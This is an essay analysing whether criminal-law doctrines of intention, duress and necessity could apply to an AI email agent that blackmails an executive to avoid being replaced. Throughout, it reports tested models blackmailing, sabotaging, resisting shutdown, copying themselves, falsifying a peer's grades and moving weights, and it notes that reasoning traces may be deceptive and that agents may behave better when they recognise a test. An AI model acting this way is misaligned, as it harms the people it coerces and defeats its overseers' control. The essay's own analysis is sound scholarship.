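Computer scientists have tried to state the difference between an aim and a side effect precisely enough to test it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from a simple question: would the agent still have done it if doing it had made no difference to the outcome? They describe a situation with a causal model, a set of equations that show how each event depends on others. They also assume that the agent has beliefs about how likely the outcomes are, and a utility for each, a number that measures how much the agent prefers it. The agent intends to affect an outcome by doing *a* if both of these conditions hold:

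- If the outcome were fixed at what *a* would produce, some alternative act *b* would be at least as good for the agent as *a*. In symbols, EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*b*, with the outcome fixed), where EU is expected utility.
- If the agent has several reasons for acting, the outcome belongs to a set that meets the first condition as a whole, and no smaller part of the set does so.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that staying in operation has a value of 100 to the email agent, that sending the threat has a value of -20, and that the threat is sure to work. Sending it yields 80, and silence yields 0. If the executive were going to cancel the replacement whatever the agent did, silence would yield 100 and sending the threat only 80. The agent would then have no reason to send it, so it intended the cancellation. If the executive were going to be distressed whatever the agent did, silence would still end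 in replacement and yield 0. The agent would still send the threat, so the distress was a side effect.

The condition about sets deals with mixed motives. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb where two people are having lunch because he wants both of them dead. If one were going to die anyway, he would still plant the bomb to kill the other, so a test that considered each death separately would find that he intended neither. He would lose his reason to act only if both were going to die anyway, so under the condition about sets he intends both deaths.

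Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also argue that someone who acts with a gun to their head intends the act if the model includes the option of refusing and dying, but not if it includes only the act the gunman demands. American law fits the model with both options, since the Supreme Court held that Keshia Dixon knew what she was doing when she bought guns under threat. The email agent also had the option of not sending the message.

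This definition excludes side effects, so it would not cover the executive's death if the agent needed only his absence. Ashton extended it to include oblique intent. Following the Law Commission, Ashton's test is whether the side effect would be almost certain if the plan succeeded, even if the plan is likely to fail. If a bomb on a plane has only a one in ten chance of exploding, the bomber still obliquely intends the deaths, because they are almost certain if it explodes.

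But a court cannot look up a language model's utilities, so Ward and colleagues propose a version that relies on behaviour. An investigator guarantees an outcome, tells the agent, and sees whether it acts differently. If it does, it was acting at least partly to bring that outcome about. In one of their examples, a robot fetches coffee and resists attempts to switch it off until it has finished. If nobody were going to switch it off, it would not need to resist, so it intends to stay on in order to fetch the coffee.

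The researchers tried the test on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 intended its earlier answer to get the user medical help. In another exchange, they told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It dropped hints, continued when the user said "apple", and stopped once the user mentioned a banana.

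One trial gave a misleading result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had been trying to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised the subject until the word "C-4" appeared, or that the word made it put more weight on avoiding harm. On either explanation, the extra sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make C-4.

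Anthropic's control runs resemble this kind of test. The models blackmailed nobody when they faced no threat of replacement, which suggests that they used blackmail to avoid being replaced. But Google DeepMind's researchers found that deleting a few dramatic words sharply reduced Gemini's sabotage, so changing the facts may also alter a model's behaviour by changing the cues. Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural test matches the definition based on beliefs and utilities only for an agent that chooses the best policy in every variation of its situation. They acknowledge that it is unclear how far language models do this.

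### Intention as a score

These definitions give a yes or a no. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis in computer science, measures the evidence of intention on a scale. The method uses three probabilities that an outcome will occur: *P* under the agent's actual policy, meaning its rule for choosing what to do; *P*max under the policy most likely to produce the outcome; and *P*min under the policy least likely to do so. Two quantities follow:

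- Agency = *P*max − *P*min. This measures how much difference the agent could have made.
- Intention quotient = (*P* − *P*min) / (*P*max − *P*min). This measures how close the agent came to doing everything it could to bring the outcome about.

The numbers in the next table are invented. The outcome is the trapped executive's death. The verdicts use the thresholds from Cano Córdoba's experiment, where any finding requires an agency of at least 0.5, a quotient of 0.75 or more is evidence of intention, and a quotient of 0.25 or less is evidence against it.

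| Invented case | *P*min | *P*max | *P* | Agency | Quotient | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent controls the only alarm and cancels nine calls in ten | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.90 | Evidence of intention |
| It controls the only alarm and cancels half the calls | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Inconclusive |
| It controls the only alarm and cancels one call in twenty | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.05 | Evidence against intention |
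| It cancels nine calls in ten, but a colleague has almost certainly phoned for help | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.90 | Inconclusive, because the agency is too low |

When a case is inconclusive, the method adds scenarios that differ slightly from the real one. Cano Córdoba tried this on a simulated accident in which a car hit a pedestrian on a slippery road, with a parked truck blocking the view. The quotient was 0.73, but the agency was only 0.18 because the car could do little to affect the outcome in those conditions. Adding 20 variations in the road surface, the view and the pedestrian's caution raised the average quotient to 0.84 and the agency to 0.50, enough for a finding of intention. The finding was correct, since Cano Córdoba had programmed the car to hit the pedestrian if it could.

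A car programmed to ignore the pedestrian scored 0.53 even with 100 scenarios, and a cautious one scored 0.14. Cano Córdoba suggests that recklessness and negligence would produce mid-range scores. But the method can give the wrong result when the car has a mistaken belief. If a car misreads speed limits of 30 as 80, it will appear to be speeding on purpose in every slow zone.

A more serious difficulty for a criminal court is that the score does not separate aims from side effects. The agent in the first row would score 0.90 whether it cancelled the call to kill the executive or only to keep him away from the controls. A score of 0.90 also does not mean there is a 90% probability that the agent intended the death, so a jury could not compare it directly with the standard of proof. And the calculation needs a model of everything relevant that could have happened. The traffic simulation had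 about 120,000 states, and nobody could make a comparable list for an office full of people writing emails.

In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose a broader measure. Evaluators would score a system from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence, then average the scores. A hypothetical assistant that drafts contracts scores about 3.0, a level at which they recommend safeguards such as having a lawyer approve key clauses. They say the test still needs validation and warn that systems might act differently under evaluation. Even a validated score would describe a system's general capabilities. It might help a company decide how closely to supervise its email agent, but a jury would learn little from it about why the agent sent a particular email.

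### What a court would have to go on

Lagioia and Sartor describe three ways to prove what a system intended. Investigators can inspect its internal workings, obtain a report from the system itself, or infer its intention from the likely consequences of what it did. Inspection may fail because the system has changed since the event or because nobody can read a neural network well enough. The third method is familiar from criminal trials of people. If someone acted with full awareness and the result was highly likely, they probably meant it. Jurors in England and the United States may draw this conclusion but do not have to.

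In the email case, a prosecutor would probably begin with the logs. They could show which messages the agent opened, what it drafted and when it sent the threat. If the agent had never opened the message about the affair, the prosecution would have to explain how it could have threatened to reveal the affair. If it had first asked colleagues to intervene and resorted to blackmail only after they refused, the change of approach would suggest an aim, much as Gervais and Nay argue from their coding trials. But a record of what the agent read and did would not establish why it did it.

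The agent's chain of thought seems to fill this gap, but it may be unreliable evidence. GPT-4.5's remark about using the executive's personal situation reads like a confession, yet Salib himself warns that it is uncertain how accurately such reasoning reflects the logic behind a model's actions. The text might be a plausible story attached to a choice the model would have made anyway, as when people explain sincerely but wrongly why they bought something. It might also be deceptive. Lagioia and Sartor point out that designers could build a system to lie about its internal states when the truth would interfere with its objectives, such as profits. And if the Claude 4 models were continuing a dramatic story, as Kutasov and colleagues think, their reasoning may be part of that story.

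These doubts make the reasoning weaker evidence, but not worthless. Jurors also read diaries and text messages whose writers may have deceived themselves or others, and they look for other evidence to support them. With a model, an expert can also test whether the reasoning affected what it did. The expert could remove the sentence about the affair from the reasoning, let the model continue from that point, and see whether it still wrote the threat. If the threat appeared whatever the reasoning contained, the reasoning would be poor evidence of why the agent wrote it.

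Experts could test the facts in the same way, by restoring the mailbox and changing one thing at a time. If a new message announced that the company had dropped the replacement, an agent that had been trying to prevent it should stop making threats. If the executive had already told his family and colleagues about the affair, the secret would be useless as leverage, and an agent that had been using it that way should try something else. An agent that was only playing out a familiar scene might go on threatening him in both versions. Experts should also reword details that ought to make no difference, to find out how much the agent was responding to cues.

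The useful evidence from rerunning the agent is how the rate of threats changes when the facts change. If the agent made the threat in 60 of 100 identical reruns but in none once the replacement was cancelled, that would be much stronger evidence of an aim than if the rate had stayed at 60. A rate of 60 in 100 would not mean there was a 60% chance that the agent intended the original threat, because a person who might have held back on another day can still have acted deliberately.

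Reruns also depend on the cooperation of people who may be defendants. An expert would need the same version of the model, the deployer's instructions and the contents of the mailbox. The developer may have the only copy of the model, and the deployer may have deleted the rest. If the developer has withdrawn the model by the time of the trial, the prosecutor may have only the logs and any reasoning that somebody saved. Even if a rerun is possible, the agent might recognise it as a test and behave better than it did in the office.

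## Is the threat of shutdown duress?

If a court found that the email agent had meant to coerce the executive, the agent's lawyer could still argue that it acted only to escape deletion. Judges deliberately keep the legal defence of duress much narrower than the everyday sense of the word, which might cover this situation. In *R v Hasan*, Lord Bingham said that he would lean "towards tightening rather than relaxing" the conditions of the defence. Ireland's Law Reform Commission (2006) quotes this passage in a consultation paper on duress and necessity.

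### What the defence requires

Section 2.09 of the Model Penal Code, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Appendix*, gives a defence to someone who commits a crime because of unlawful force, or a threat of it, against themselves or another person. The defence applies only if "a person of reasonable firmness" in the same situation could not have resisted the pressure. People who recklessly put themselves in a situation where they were likely to face such pressure lose the defence.

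The common-law defence is stricter than the Code's. The American treatise *Understanding Criminal Law* (2022) lists its elements under *General Principles*. Someone must have threatened to kill or seriously injure the defendant or a third party unless the defendant committed the offence. The defendant must reasonably have believed the threat, the harm must have been imminent, and obeying must have been the only reasonable way to avoid it. The defendant must not have been at fault for getting into the situation, and the charge must not be murder. The Code drops the rules on imminence and murder and accepts threats of less serious violence, but it still requires a threat of violence against a person. New York's statute, set out in the New York State Senate's *Duress*, uses much of the Code's wording but requires any threatened force to be imminent.

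English law is close to the common-law list. At Hasan's trial, the judge asked the jury four questions. Did he genuinely believe that his family would be killed or seriously harmed unless he burgled the house? Would a reasonable person of his age and background have given in? Could he have avoided the burglary without harm coming to his family? Had he voluntarily put himself in a position where he knew that threats were likely? The House of Lords later made the test harder to meet. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, *Defences* (2018), a defendant's belief in the threat must now be reasonable as well as genuine. Someone who associates with criminals also loses the defence if they ought to have foreseen the threats.

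Duress does not excuse murder in England, however terrible the threat. The House of Lords decided this in *R v Howe* (1987). Lord Hailsham reasoned that "one innocent human life is at least as valuable as" the threatened person's own. *Killing Under Duress* (1989), a philosophical reply, argues that the judges took too simple a view of duress, because some acts under duress are justified and others only excusable.

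In 2006 the Law Commission recommended ending the bar on pleading duress to murder, provided that the defendant could prove a threat of death or life-threatening harm, according to its *Call for Evidence Homicide law* (2025). Dr Rogers objected that people who kill under duress decide that one innocent life is worth more than another, which is not their decision to make. The Commission is now looking at the question again, and Rozenberg, in *Murder, she wrote*, expects its consultation on defences in summer 2027 and final recommendations in 2028. For now, an agent charged in England with murdering the trapped executive could not plead duress, whether or not the court considered deletion equivalent to death.

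### Nobody threatened the email agent

Blackmail is not subject to that bar, so the email agent's plea would depend on the other elements.

| Requirement | The email agent's situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone demands a crime | The company announced a replacement and demanded nothing | Fails at common law and in England; the Code has no such rule |
| The threatened force is unlawful | The company would switch off its own software | Fails |
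| The threat is of death or serious injury | The agent faces deletion | Contested |
| The harm is imminent | Deletion is due at five o'clock that day | Arguable; the Code has no such rule |
| There is no reasonable escape | The agent could have written to other staff | Depends on the facts |
| The defendant was not at fault in facing the threat | The agent did not choose its job | Probably met |
| A person of reasonable firmness would have yielded | Nobody has settled what firmness means for software | Contested |

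Duress usually involves a demand backed by a threat. In *R v Cole* (1994), which the CPS guidance describes, a loan shark threatened a man and his girlfriend with serious violence unless he repaid a debt, and the man robbed several building societies to get the money. The Court of Appeal refused him the defence because the loan shark had not told him to commit a crime. The email agent has an even weaker case because nobody demanded anything from it. The company told it what was going to happen, and it could not have prevented that by obeying.

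*Understanding Criminal Law* explains that the Code's defense is broader and can also excuse a crime that the coercer did not order, for example when violence drives a prisoner to escape. This makes the requirement that the threatened force be unlawful more important. Finkelstein, in *Duress* (1995), points out that the requirement hardly matters when the coercer demands a crime, because nobody has a right to use force for that purpose, but that it does matter when the defendant chooses the crime. For example, someone might trespass to escape a person who is lawfully threatening force to protect a third party, and Finkelstein thinks duress should not excuse the trespass.

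The email agent's plea fails for the same reason, because a company may lawfully switch off its own software. Calling deletion a kind of killing would not change this. A prisoner under a lawful death sentence who blackmailed a state governor into granting a reprieve would have faced death, but not unlawful force. If a legislature came to regard deletion as killing, it would presumably restrict it, and the plea could then meet the requirement of unlawful force, but a court can't assume such a law before it exists.

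The email agent has a stronger case on timing, because its shutdown was set for five o'clock the same afternoon. That may still not be soon enough for an English judge, since *Hasan* refers to harm that will follow "immediately or almost immediately". American courts can be as strict. *General Principles* describes a Minnesota case in which armed men threatened a police informant before a trial, and he then lied in the witness box. The court rejected duress because he did not fear immediate harm as he testified, but it would have allowed the plea if he had reasonably feared being shot through the courthouse window.

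Whether the agent had a lawful way out depends on what it had already tried. It could have asked other managers to reconsider, or asked someone to keep a copy of its files. In some versions of Anthropic's test, colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, which helps the agent's case. But a defendant with no lawful options left must still show that the threatened harm was serious enough to excuse a crime.

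### Whether deletion resembles death

Courts have been reluctant to accept lesser harms. In England a threat of serious psychological injury is not enough, and in *R v Dao* (2012) the Court of Appeal was unwilling to accept a threat of false imprisonment. Threats to property, income or reputation are not enough in either country. Software is property, so a court applying current law would probably treat deletion as damage to property at most. Companies are the nearest existing comparison, because they are artificial and can commit crimes. A company that falsified its accounts to avoid liquidation could not plead duress by arguing that liquidation is equivalent to death.

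A lawyer who compares shutdown to death would have to explain what dies. An email agent consists of a model's weights, instructions, stored memory and access to tools. When a company replaces the agent, the developer may keep running the same weights for thousands of other customers. If the company also keeps the instructions and memory, it can restart the agent later, and the interruption looks more like sleep than death. The comparison to death is strongest when somebody destroys the only copy of the memory or the weights, because then nothing can continue from where the agent stopped.

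*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) raises the related problem that punishing a whole model for what one agent did would also punish "innocent" instances of that model, meaning other running copies. A defence lawyer must likewise decide whether the defendant is the single instance or the model. Deletion may end the instance, but so may closing an ordinary chat window, which few people think of as a death. If the defendant is the model, one company's decision to replace an email agent does not come close to ending it.

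Even permanent deletion would have to be a loss *to the agent* for the comparison to hold. English law requires the defendant to have had "good cause to fear" death or serious injury. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) accepts that agents in tests have resisted shutdown and, in a few cases, tried to copy themselves elsewhere, but denies that this shows anything like a human desire to stay alive. The behaviour does not settle whether deletion would be a loss to the agent, because a system could protect itself to finish its work without caring whether it survives.

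The threat must also be what drove the defendant to act. *SurvAIval* (2026) tested agents on long tasks with tools and recorded the reasons they gave for self-preserving conduct. They mentioned what would happen to themselves in 37% of these episodes, the task in 30%, and other people in 19%. A coding agent asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Agents resisted a cost cut at least as often when it threatened an ordinary tool (64%) as when it threatened them (51%), and in the tool case none cited its own fate.

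The researchers caution that stated reasons do not establish motives, although the changes in behaviour were consistent with the reasons given. These results make it risky to assume that an agent facing deletion acted to avoid it. An agent that resisted to save the clinic's notes might have had a better reason than one that resisted to save itself, but losing files is not in itself a threat of death or serious injury.

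### Firmness that somebody trained

English juries compare the defendant with a sober person of reasonable firmness who shares the defendant's relevant characteristics. Under *R v Bowen* (1996), these can include age, sex, pregnancy, serious physical disability and recognised mental illness. Low intelligence does not count, nor does being easily swayed, unless a recognised condition causes it. The judge in Hasan's trial justified the objective test by telling the jury that "everybody has to be judged by the same standards".

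It is unclear what an email agent should be compared with. A human clerk in its position would be losing a job, and a person of reasonable firmness does not blackmail a manager over that. If the agent is compared with other AI agents, the answer depends on when the comparison is made. Blackmail was normal among the leading models in Anthropic's 2025 test, but not among newer Claude models. A standard based on these rates can't be right, because the worse developers trained their models, the easier the excuse would be to obtain, and the test is supposed to hold defendants to a standard.

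An agent's readiness to give in to a threat depends heavily on its developer's training choices, whereas a person's courage depends partly on temperament and upbringing, which nobody designed for the purpose. A court could ask how a carefully trained agent would have responded, but it would then be assessing the developer's care. If the agent gave in because of poor training, the closest human characteristic is suggestibility, which juries must disregard under *Bowen*.

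According to the Attorney-General's Department, Australia's federal criminal code asks whether the offence was a reasonable response to the threat, which implies that people must sometimes endure the harm instead. This test would be easier to apply to software than one based on a person of ordinary firmness, because a court would not have to imagine a typical agent. It would probably not help the email agent, since a court could say that an office tool should accept replacement rather than threaten somebody's family life.

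### Duress of circumstances

An English lawyer might get around the lack of a demand by pleading duress of circumstances, which covers people who commit a crime because of a danger, even though nobody has demanded the crime. The Law Commission gives the example of a driver who speeds away dangerously when someone with a gun approaches the car at a traffic light. The gunman has not told the driver to drive dangerously, but the driver reasonably believes that it is the only way to avoid death or serious injury.

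Judges developed the defence largely in driving cases. In *R v Conway* (1988), the Court of Appeal said it did not matter whether the defence was called duress or necessity. In *R v Martin*, it held that the defendant must have acted reasonably and proportionately. It told juries to ask whether the defendant acted because of a reasonable fear of death or serious injury and, if so, whether a sober person of reasonable firmness would have done the same.

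This version fits the email agent's situation better, since the agent received bad news and chose its own response. But it only solves the problem that nobody demanded the crime. The agent would still need to show a danger comparable to death and persuade a jury that blackmail was a reasonable and proportionate response. A court would also hesitate to treat a lawful decision as the kind of danger that excuses crime, because anyone facing lawful force could then plead the same defence. Weighing the harm avoided against the harm done belongs to necessity, which is a separate defence in most American law.

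### Why the law excuses people under threat

A supporter of the agent could reply that these rules were written with human bodies in mind and that judges should look at their purpose, though scholars disagree about what it is.

Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher, argued that "no law can oblige a man to abandon his own preservation". Someone who will die now unless they break the law gains time by breaking it, even if the state executes them later. This reasoning fits the email agent well, because it faces deletion at five o'clock and a court could hardly threaten it with anything worse. But it follows only that threatening the agent with punishment would be pointless. Developers can change an agent's behaviour through training, and the law can still deter the people who build and deploy it.

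The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen opposed the duress excuse on similar grounds of social benefit. *Understanding Criminal Law* recounts that he thought the law should be clearest when the temptation to commit crime was strongest, and that he feared criminals could give their helpers immunity by threatening them. That fear applies strongly to software, because anyone with access to an agent's server could threaten to delete the agent. If the excuse were available, a gang could routinely include the threat in its instructions.

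Another explanation is that the threat overpowers the defendant's will. In the Irish case of *Attorney General v Whelan* (1933), a man armed with a revolver brought stolen coins to Peter Whelan's house, and Whelan accepted some of the money. The jury found that he had acted under threats of immediate death or serious violence. The trial judge thought this could only reduce the sentence, but the appeal court acquitted him. It held that for duress to be a defence, the threats must "overbear the ordinary power of human resistance".

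Taken literally, this is a poor description of most duress. Whelan chose to take the money because he did not want to be shot. The Irish Law Reform Commission prefers to speak of constrained choice, which it contrasts with the case of a driver who makes no choice because a storm blows the car into a pedestrian. The official commentary printed with the Hawaii State Legislature's *Duress* likewise treats the conduct as voluntary and says that the law should not condemn what most people would do.

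Before finding that a threat overpowered an email agent, a court would need evidence that the agent would otherwise have obeyed the law. Anthropic's control runs provide some evidence of this, since they produced no blackmail. The leak test provides evidence against it, since some agents leaked information without any threat of replacement. GPT-4.5's reasoning about how to use the executive's secret also reads like planning, though people under duress can plan carefully too.

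Finkelstein argues instead that a person who acts under duress does wrong and is responsible for it. On her view, we do not punish them because we understand the choice, which came from a trait we endorse, such as loyalty or prudence. The Code's official commentary includes a related argument, that the law is "hypocritical" if it imposes a standard that judges are not prepared to say they could meet themselves.

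It is fairly easy to understand why an agent resists shutdown. *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains that continuing to operate is useful for almost any goal, so a system that pursues goals strongly enough can be expected to protect itself. It may even work out how its off switch works and try to disable it. But we can predict this trait without endorsing it. People value each other's wish to live, but few companies want their email software to have that wish. A judge who would give in to a gunman can therefore say, without hypocrisy, that an email agent should let itself be switched off. This could change if people came to believe that some AI systems had lives of their own to lose, so Finkelstein's account leaves more room than the others for excusing an agent.

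### Hallevy's case for extending defences

The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy has argued for longer than most that criminal law can apply to machines. In *Liability for Crimes Involving Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2015), he says that perhaps nobody should impose criminal liability on technology, but that "this odd consequence is inevitable" unless the law's basic definitions change. He applies the same approach to defences, which he calls "negative fault elements", including those that concern the offender and those that concern the act. This is fair, because a state that uses its ordinary definitions to convict a machine needs a reason to withhold the ordinary defences.

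In *Can Androids Plead Automatism?*, a review of Hallevy's earlier book *When Robots Kill*, Charney objects that he never clearly states the minimum abilities a machine needs to be guilty. She also argues that the AI of the time lacked the awareness and volition his theory demands. Recent agents weaken the second objection, because they can read about a threat, work out what it means for them and plan a response. The first objection remains, and it is harder to answer for duress than for the offence. A court might infer an agent's purpose from its actions, but it would still need to know whether the agent could fear anything, and whether it had a life or body that someone could threaten.

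The result could be a defendant that can be guilty but almost never excused. Companies are already in much the same position, and few people object because companies do not suffer. Anyone who thinks an agent might suffer has a stronger reason to object to treating it this way. Gervais and Nay avoid the problem by not attributing a guilty mind to the agent, which leaves nothing to excuse.

### When an outsider makes the threat

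Suppose an outsider breaks into the company's server and tells the email agent to redirect a supplier's payments or be wiped. The two clearest objections to the original plea would no longer apply, because a person has demanded a particular crime and that person has no right to delete the agent. The plea would still depend on whether deletion is like death and what "reasonable firmness" means for software.

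The agent would also have to explain why it did not warn the company's security staff, much as a human defendant must explain not going to the police. Hasan said he had no chance to go to the police because a man who claimed to have a gun drove him to the house and stayed nearby. An agent that can send an email in seconds would find this harder to argue. Experts could also rerun the agent with the same instruction and no threat. If it still redirected the payments, the threat did not cause the crime.

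The plea fits better if the outsider threatens to kill an employee unless the agent moves the money, because the threatened harm is certainly death and the victim is certainly a person. The Code covers threats to anyone, and English law covers threats to someone for whose safety the defendant would reasonably regard himself as responsible. Many people would want the agent to move the money. But the plea would probably never matter in practice, because a prosecutor would charge the outsider under the rule of innocent agency.

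### When the agent protects another model

In the experiments by Potter's team, models inflated a peer model's grades or moved its weights to save it from shutdown. Duress can cover threats to third parties, so the grading model need not have been in danger itself. The plea still fails because the peer is not a person, its owner was entitled to shut it down, and nobody told the grading model to falsify anything.

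This problem remains when the peer is a human employee, as in the replication. A human supervisor who falsified a colleague's assessment to save the colleague's job would have no defence of duress, because losing a job is an economic harm. Finkelstein's account explains why we might still feel some sympathy for the supervisor, since loyalty is a trait that people endorse.

The models also had a lawful alternative, which was to refuse openly, as Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to do. Anyone arguing duress for a model that secretly changed the grades would have to explain why it could not have refused openly too.

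### When the agent threatens a human

An agent's threats might also lead a person to commit a crime. Courts may well have to deal with this case first, because the defendant is human and they can decide it without answering questions about machine minds.

Suppose the executive gives in to the email agent and falsifies a report to justify cancelling the replacement. He could not plead duress, because the agent threatened only his reputation. LaFave and Scott, whom Finkelstein cites, argued that threats to property or reputation should in principle be enough for duress, but courts have generally not agreed. The executive could still ask for a lighter sentence.

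The problem changes if the agent threatens someone's life. Suppose it also controls the building's doors and ventilation, and tells an engineer that it will leave a colleague trapped without air unless the engineer destroys the new system. The engineer would have a strong plea of duress if a human had made this threat, but the common-law defence requires a threat from a human being. The treatise gives a rabid dog and a lightning storm as examples of threats that fall outside duress but might support a plea of necessity.

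The difference can affect the verdict. *Understanding Criminal Law* describes a driver on a narrow mountain road with an injured person lying ahead. If someone forces the driver to run the person over, the Code allows a plea of duress. If the brakes fail and the driver runs the person over to avoid going off the cliff, the Code does not allow the plea, because the danger has no human source. A court would have to decide whether an agent more closely resembles a person or a natural hazard, since it is neither. The court might treat the threat as human if somebody had instructed the agent to make it, but nobody had in the running example.

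In England the classification might make little difference. *Duress of circumstances?* (2005), a post on a New Zealand criminal-law blog, notes that Lord Bingham in *Hasan* assigned threats "not of human origin" to necessity. But English courts have largely merged necessity with duress of circumstances, which has the same main conditions as duress by threats. In Australia the engineer might have to rely on necessity. The Judicial Commission of New South Wales records that the High Court confirmed in 2024, in *The King v Anna Rowan*, that duress of circumstances is not part of Australian common law.

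Finkelstein thinks the law should probably stop distinguishing between defences by the source of the threat. The engineer's case supports her, because the colleague is in the same danger and the engineer has the same choice whether a person or a program controls the air.

### Why a company cannot borrow the excuse

A developer or deployer facing charges could not rely on the agent's duress as a defence, even if a court accepted that the agent had acted under duress. Duress excuses only the person who was under pressure. According to the CPS guidance, an accomplice can be convicted of the full offence even if the main offender has a defence of duress.

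In *Regina Respondent and Howe Appellant* (1987), the House of Lords held that someone who forces another person to kill can be guilty of murder even if the person they forced is guilty only of manslaughter.

In the running example, the developer faced no threat, and the deployer itself planned the deletion. Either might be charged with its own recklessness in giving the agent access to the mailbox, and the agent's fear of deletion would not be a defense to that charge. If anything, raising that fear would help the prosecution, because the company would be conceding that its agent had blackmailed someone deliberately.

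Duress is an excuse, so the agent's wrong would remain even if the agent escaped blame for it. A company would therefore still have a wrong to answer for where its guilt depends on the agent's, as it would under *respondeat superior* if a court treated the agent like an employee. An engineer who gave in to the agent's threat to a colleague's life might escape blame too, but because of the engineer's own fear, not the agent's.

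## Can necessity or self-defence justify resisting shutdown?

A plea of duress concedes that the agent did wrong. The agent's lawyer would have to plead necessity or self-defence to argue instead that threatening the executive was right because letting the shutdown go ahead would have been worse.

### What necessity requires

Section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code, "Choice of Evils", justifies conduct that the actor believes is necessary to avoid a harm to himself or another. The harm avoided must be greater than the harm the offence exists to prevent. The defence is not available if another rule already deals with the situation, or if the legislature plainly meant to exclude it. Law professors teach this version more often than courts apply it. According to Hoffheimer's *Codifying Necessity*, the federal government and most states have refused to enact any general necessity defence, and the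 states that have one restrict it heavily. Delaware's statute, which appears in PocketLaw's *Justification*, requires an emergency that arose through no fault of the defendant and a danger that "clearly" outweighs the harm done.

The official commentary on the Hawaii State Legislature's *Choice of evils* illustrates the necessity defence with someone who drives at night without proper lights to get help with a fire. The act must be capable of preventing the harm. Hawaii's courts refused the defence to a man who abused his wife over her marijuana use, because he had already ended any danger from the marijuana by throwing it off the balcony.

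The defendant must also have had no reasonable lawful alternative. LibreTexts' *Necessity and Duress* reprints the Alaskan case of David Scharen, who left a bar drunk one freezing evening in 2009 to wait for his wife in their minivan. He started the engine to keep warm and fell asleep in the driver's seat. The court upheld his conviction for drunk driving. He could have gone back inside or asked someone for a lift, and he had created the danger himself by leaving the warm bar.

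The Code is more lenient towards people who create the danger. Someone who creates it recklessly or negligently loses the defence only against charges for which recklessness or negligence is enough. The Maine Legislature's *Competing Harms* has the same rule. Blackmail requires purpose, so under the Code a defendant who carelessly created the danger could still plead necessity to a blackmail charge.

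English law is less settled. The Law Reform Commission wrote in 2006 that English courts had never recognised necessity as such and used duress of circumstances instead. But two English cases, more than a century apart, deal directly with whether necessity can justify killing.

### The lifeboat and the twins

In 1884 the yacht *Mignonette* sank in the South Atlantic, and three men and a teenage boy, Richard Parker, escaped in an open boat with two tins of turnips. Almost three weeks later, after seven days without food and five without water, two of the men, Thomas Dudley and Edwin Stephens, killed Parker. The three survivors ate his body until a ship rescued them four days later.

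In the England and Wales High Court case *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens*, the jury found that the men would probably have died if they had not killed and eaten Parker, and that Parker would probably have died before them. The jury left the judges to decide whether the killing was murder, and they held that it was. Lord Coleridge denied that anyone has an absolute need to stay alive, since a captain may have a duty to die for the crew. He asked, "Who is to be the judge of this sort of necessity?", and objected that a necessity defence would leave the decision to the person who stood to benefit from it. Brooke (2015), who had to reconsider the case as a judge, reports in *My Talk about the Conjoined Twins case* that Dudley and Stephens served only six months in prison.

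He did so in September 2000. Jodie and Mary, as the court called them, were conjoined twins born that August in Manchester. Mary's heart and lungs barely functioned, and Jodie's heart pumped blood for both of them. Doctors expected both to die within months if they stayed joined. An operation would give Jodie a good chance of a fairly normal life but would kill Mary within minutes. Their parents, devout Catholics, refused consent, so the hospital asked the courts whether it could lawfully operate.

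In *In re A (Children) (Conjoined Twins)* (2001), all three Court of Appeal judges held that surgeons could lawfully separate Jodie from her twin Mary, although the operation would kill Mary. Lord Justice Ward saw the surgeons as defending Jodie, and argued that it would likewise be lawful to kill a six-year-old who was shooting his classmates. Lord Justice Robert Walker emphasised that the operation's purpose was to save Jodie, not to kill Mary. Lord Justice Brooke relied on necessity, using conditions from James Fitzjames Stephen: the act must be needed to avoid an inevitable and irreparable evil, must go no further than reasonably necessary, and must not do disproportionate harm.

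Brooke distinguished the lifeboat case on the ground that nobody had to choose a victim, because Mary's condition already meant she would die very early. Parker too was expected to die first, which weakens the contrast. It seems more important that the surgeons' own lives were not at risk, and that the hospital asked a court before anyone acted. *The Greater Good*, an article on the case, criticises the judges for making the preservation of life their guiding principle, and warns that a necessity defence made by judges may endanger democracy.

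A model that cancels a trapped executive's rescue call to keep itself running is much closer to Dudley than to the surgeons, because it decides in its own favour that a man should die, without consulting anyone. Even if a court treated deletion as equivalent to death, Dudley would rule out the defence in England. Hawaii's commentary would allow some killings to prevent a far greater loss of life, but killing one person to save one program would not qualify.

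### Two claims an agent might make

The email agent has a better chance, because it killed nobody. It might argue that its shutdown would have been a greater harm than the executive's distress. But *Understanding Criminal Law* explains that the judge or jury, not the defendant, decides which harm is the lesser. A court today would probably treat the loss of the agent as the loss of software its owner no longer wanted.

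A court may refuse to consider harm to anything that is not legally a person, as a case about dolphins shows. In 1977 Kenneth LeVasseur, a former research assistant, took two dolphins from a University of Hawaii laboratory and released them into the ocean. He wanted to argue that he had stolen them to prevent a greater harm to them. In *State of Hawaii v. Kenneth Le Vasseur* (1980), the Intermediate Court of Appeals of Hawaii held that a dolphin was not "another" under the choice-of-evils statute, because the legislature had defined the word to mean a person. Under the same reasoning, the defence would fail for an agent that moved another model's weights to save it from deletion, as some did in the experiments by Potter's team. An agent protecting itself could argue that the statute also covers harm to the actor, but it would have to be a person to count as the actor.

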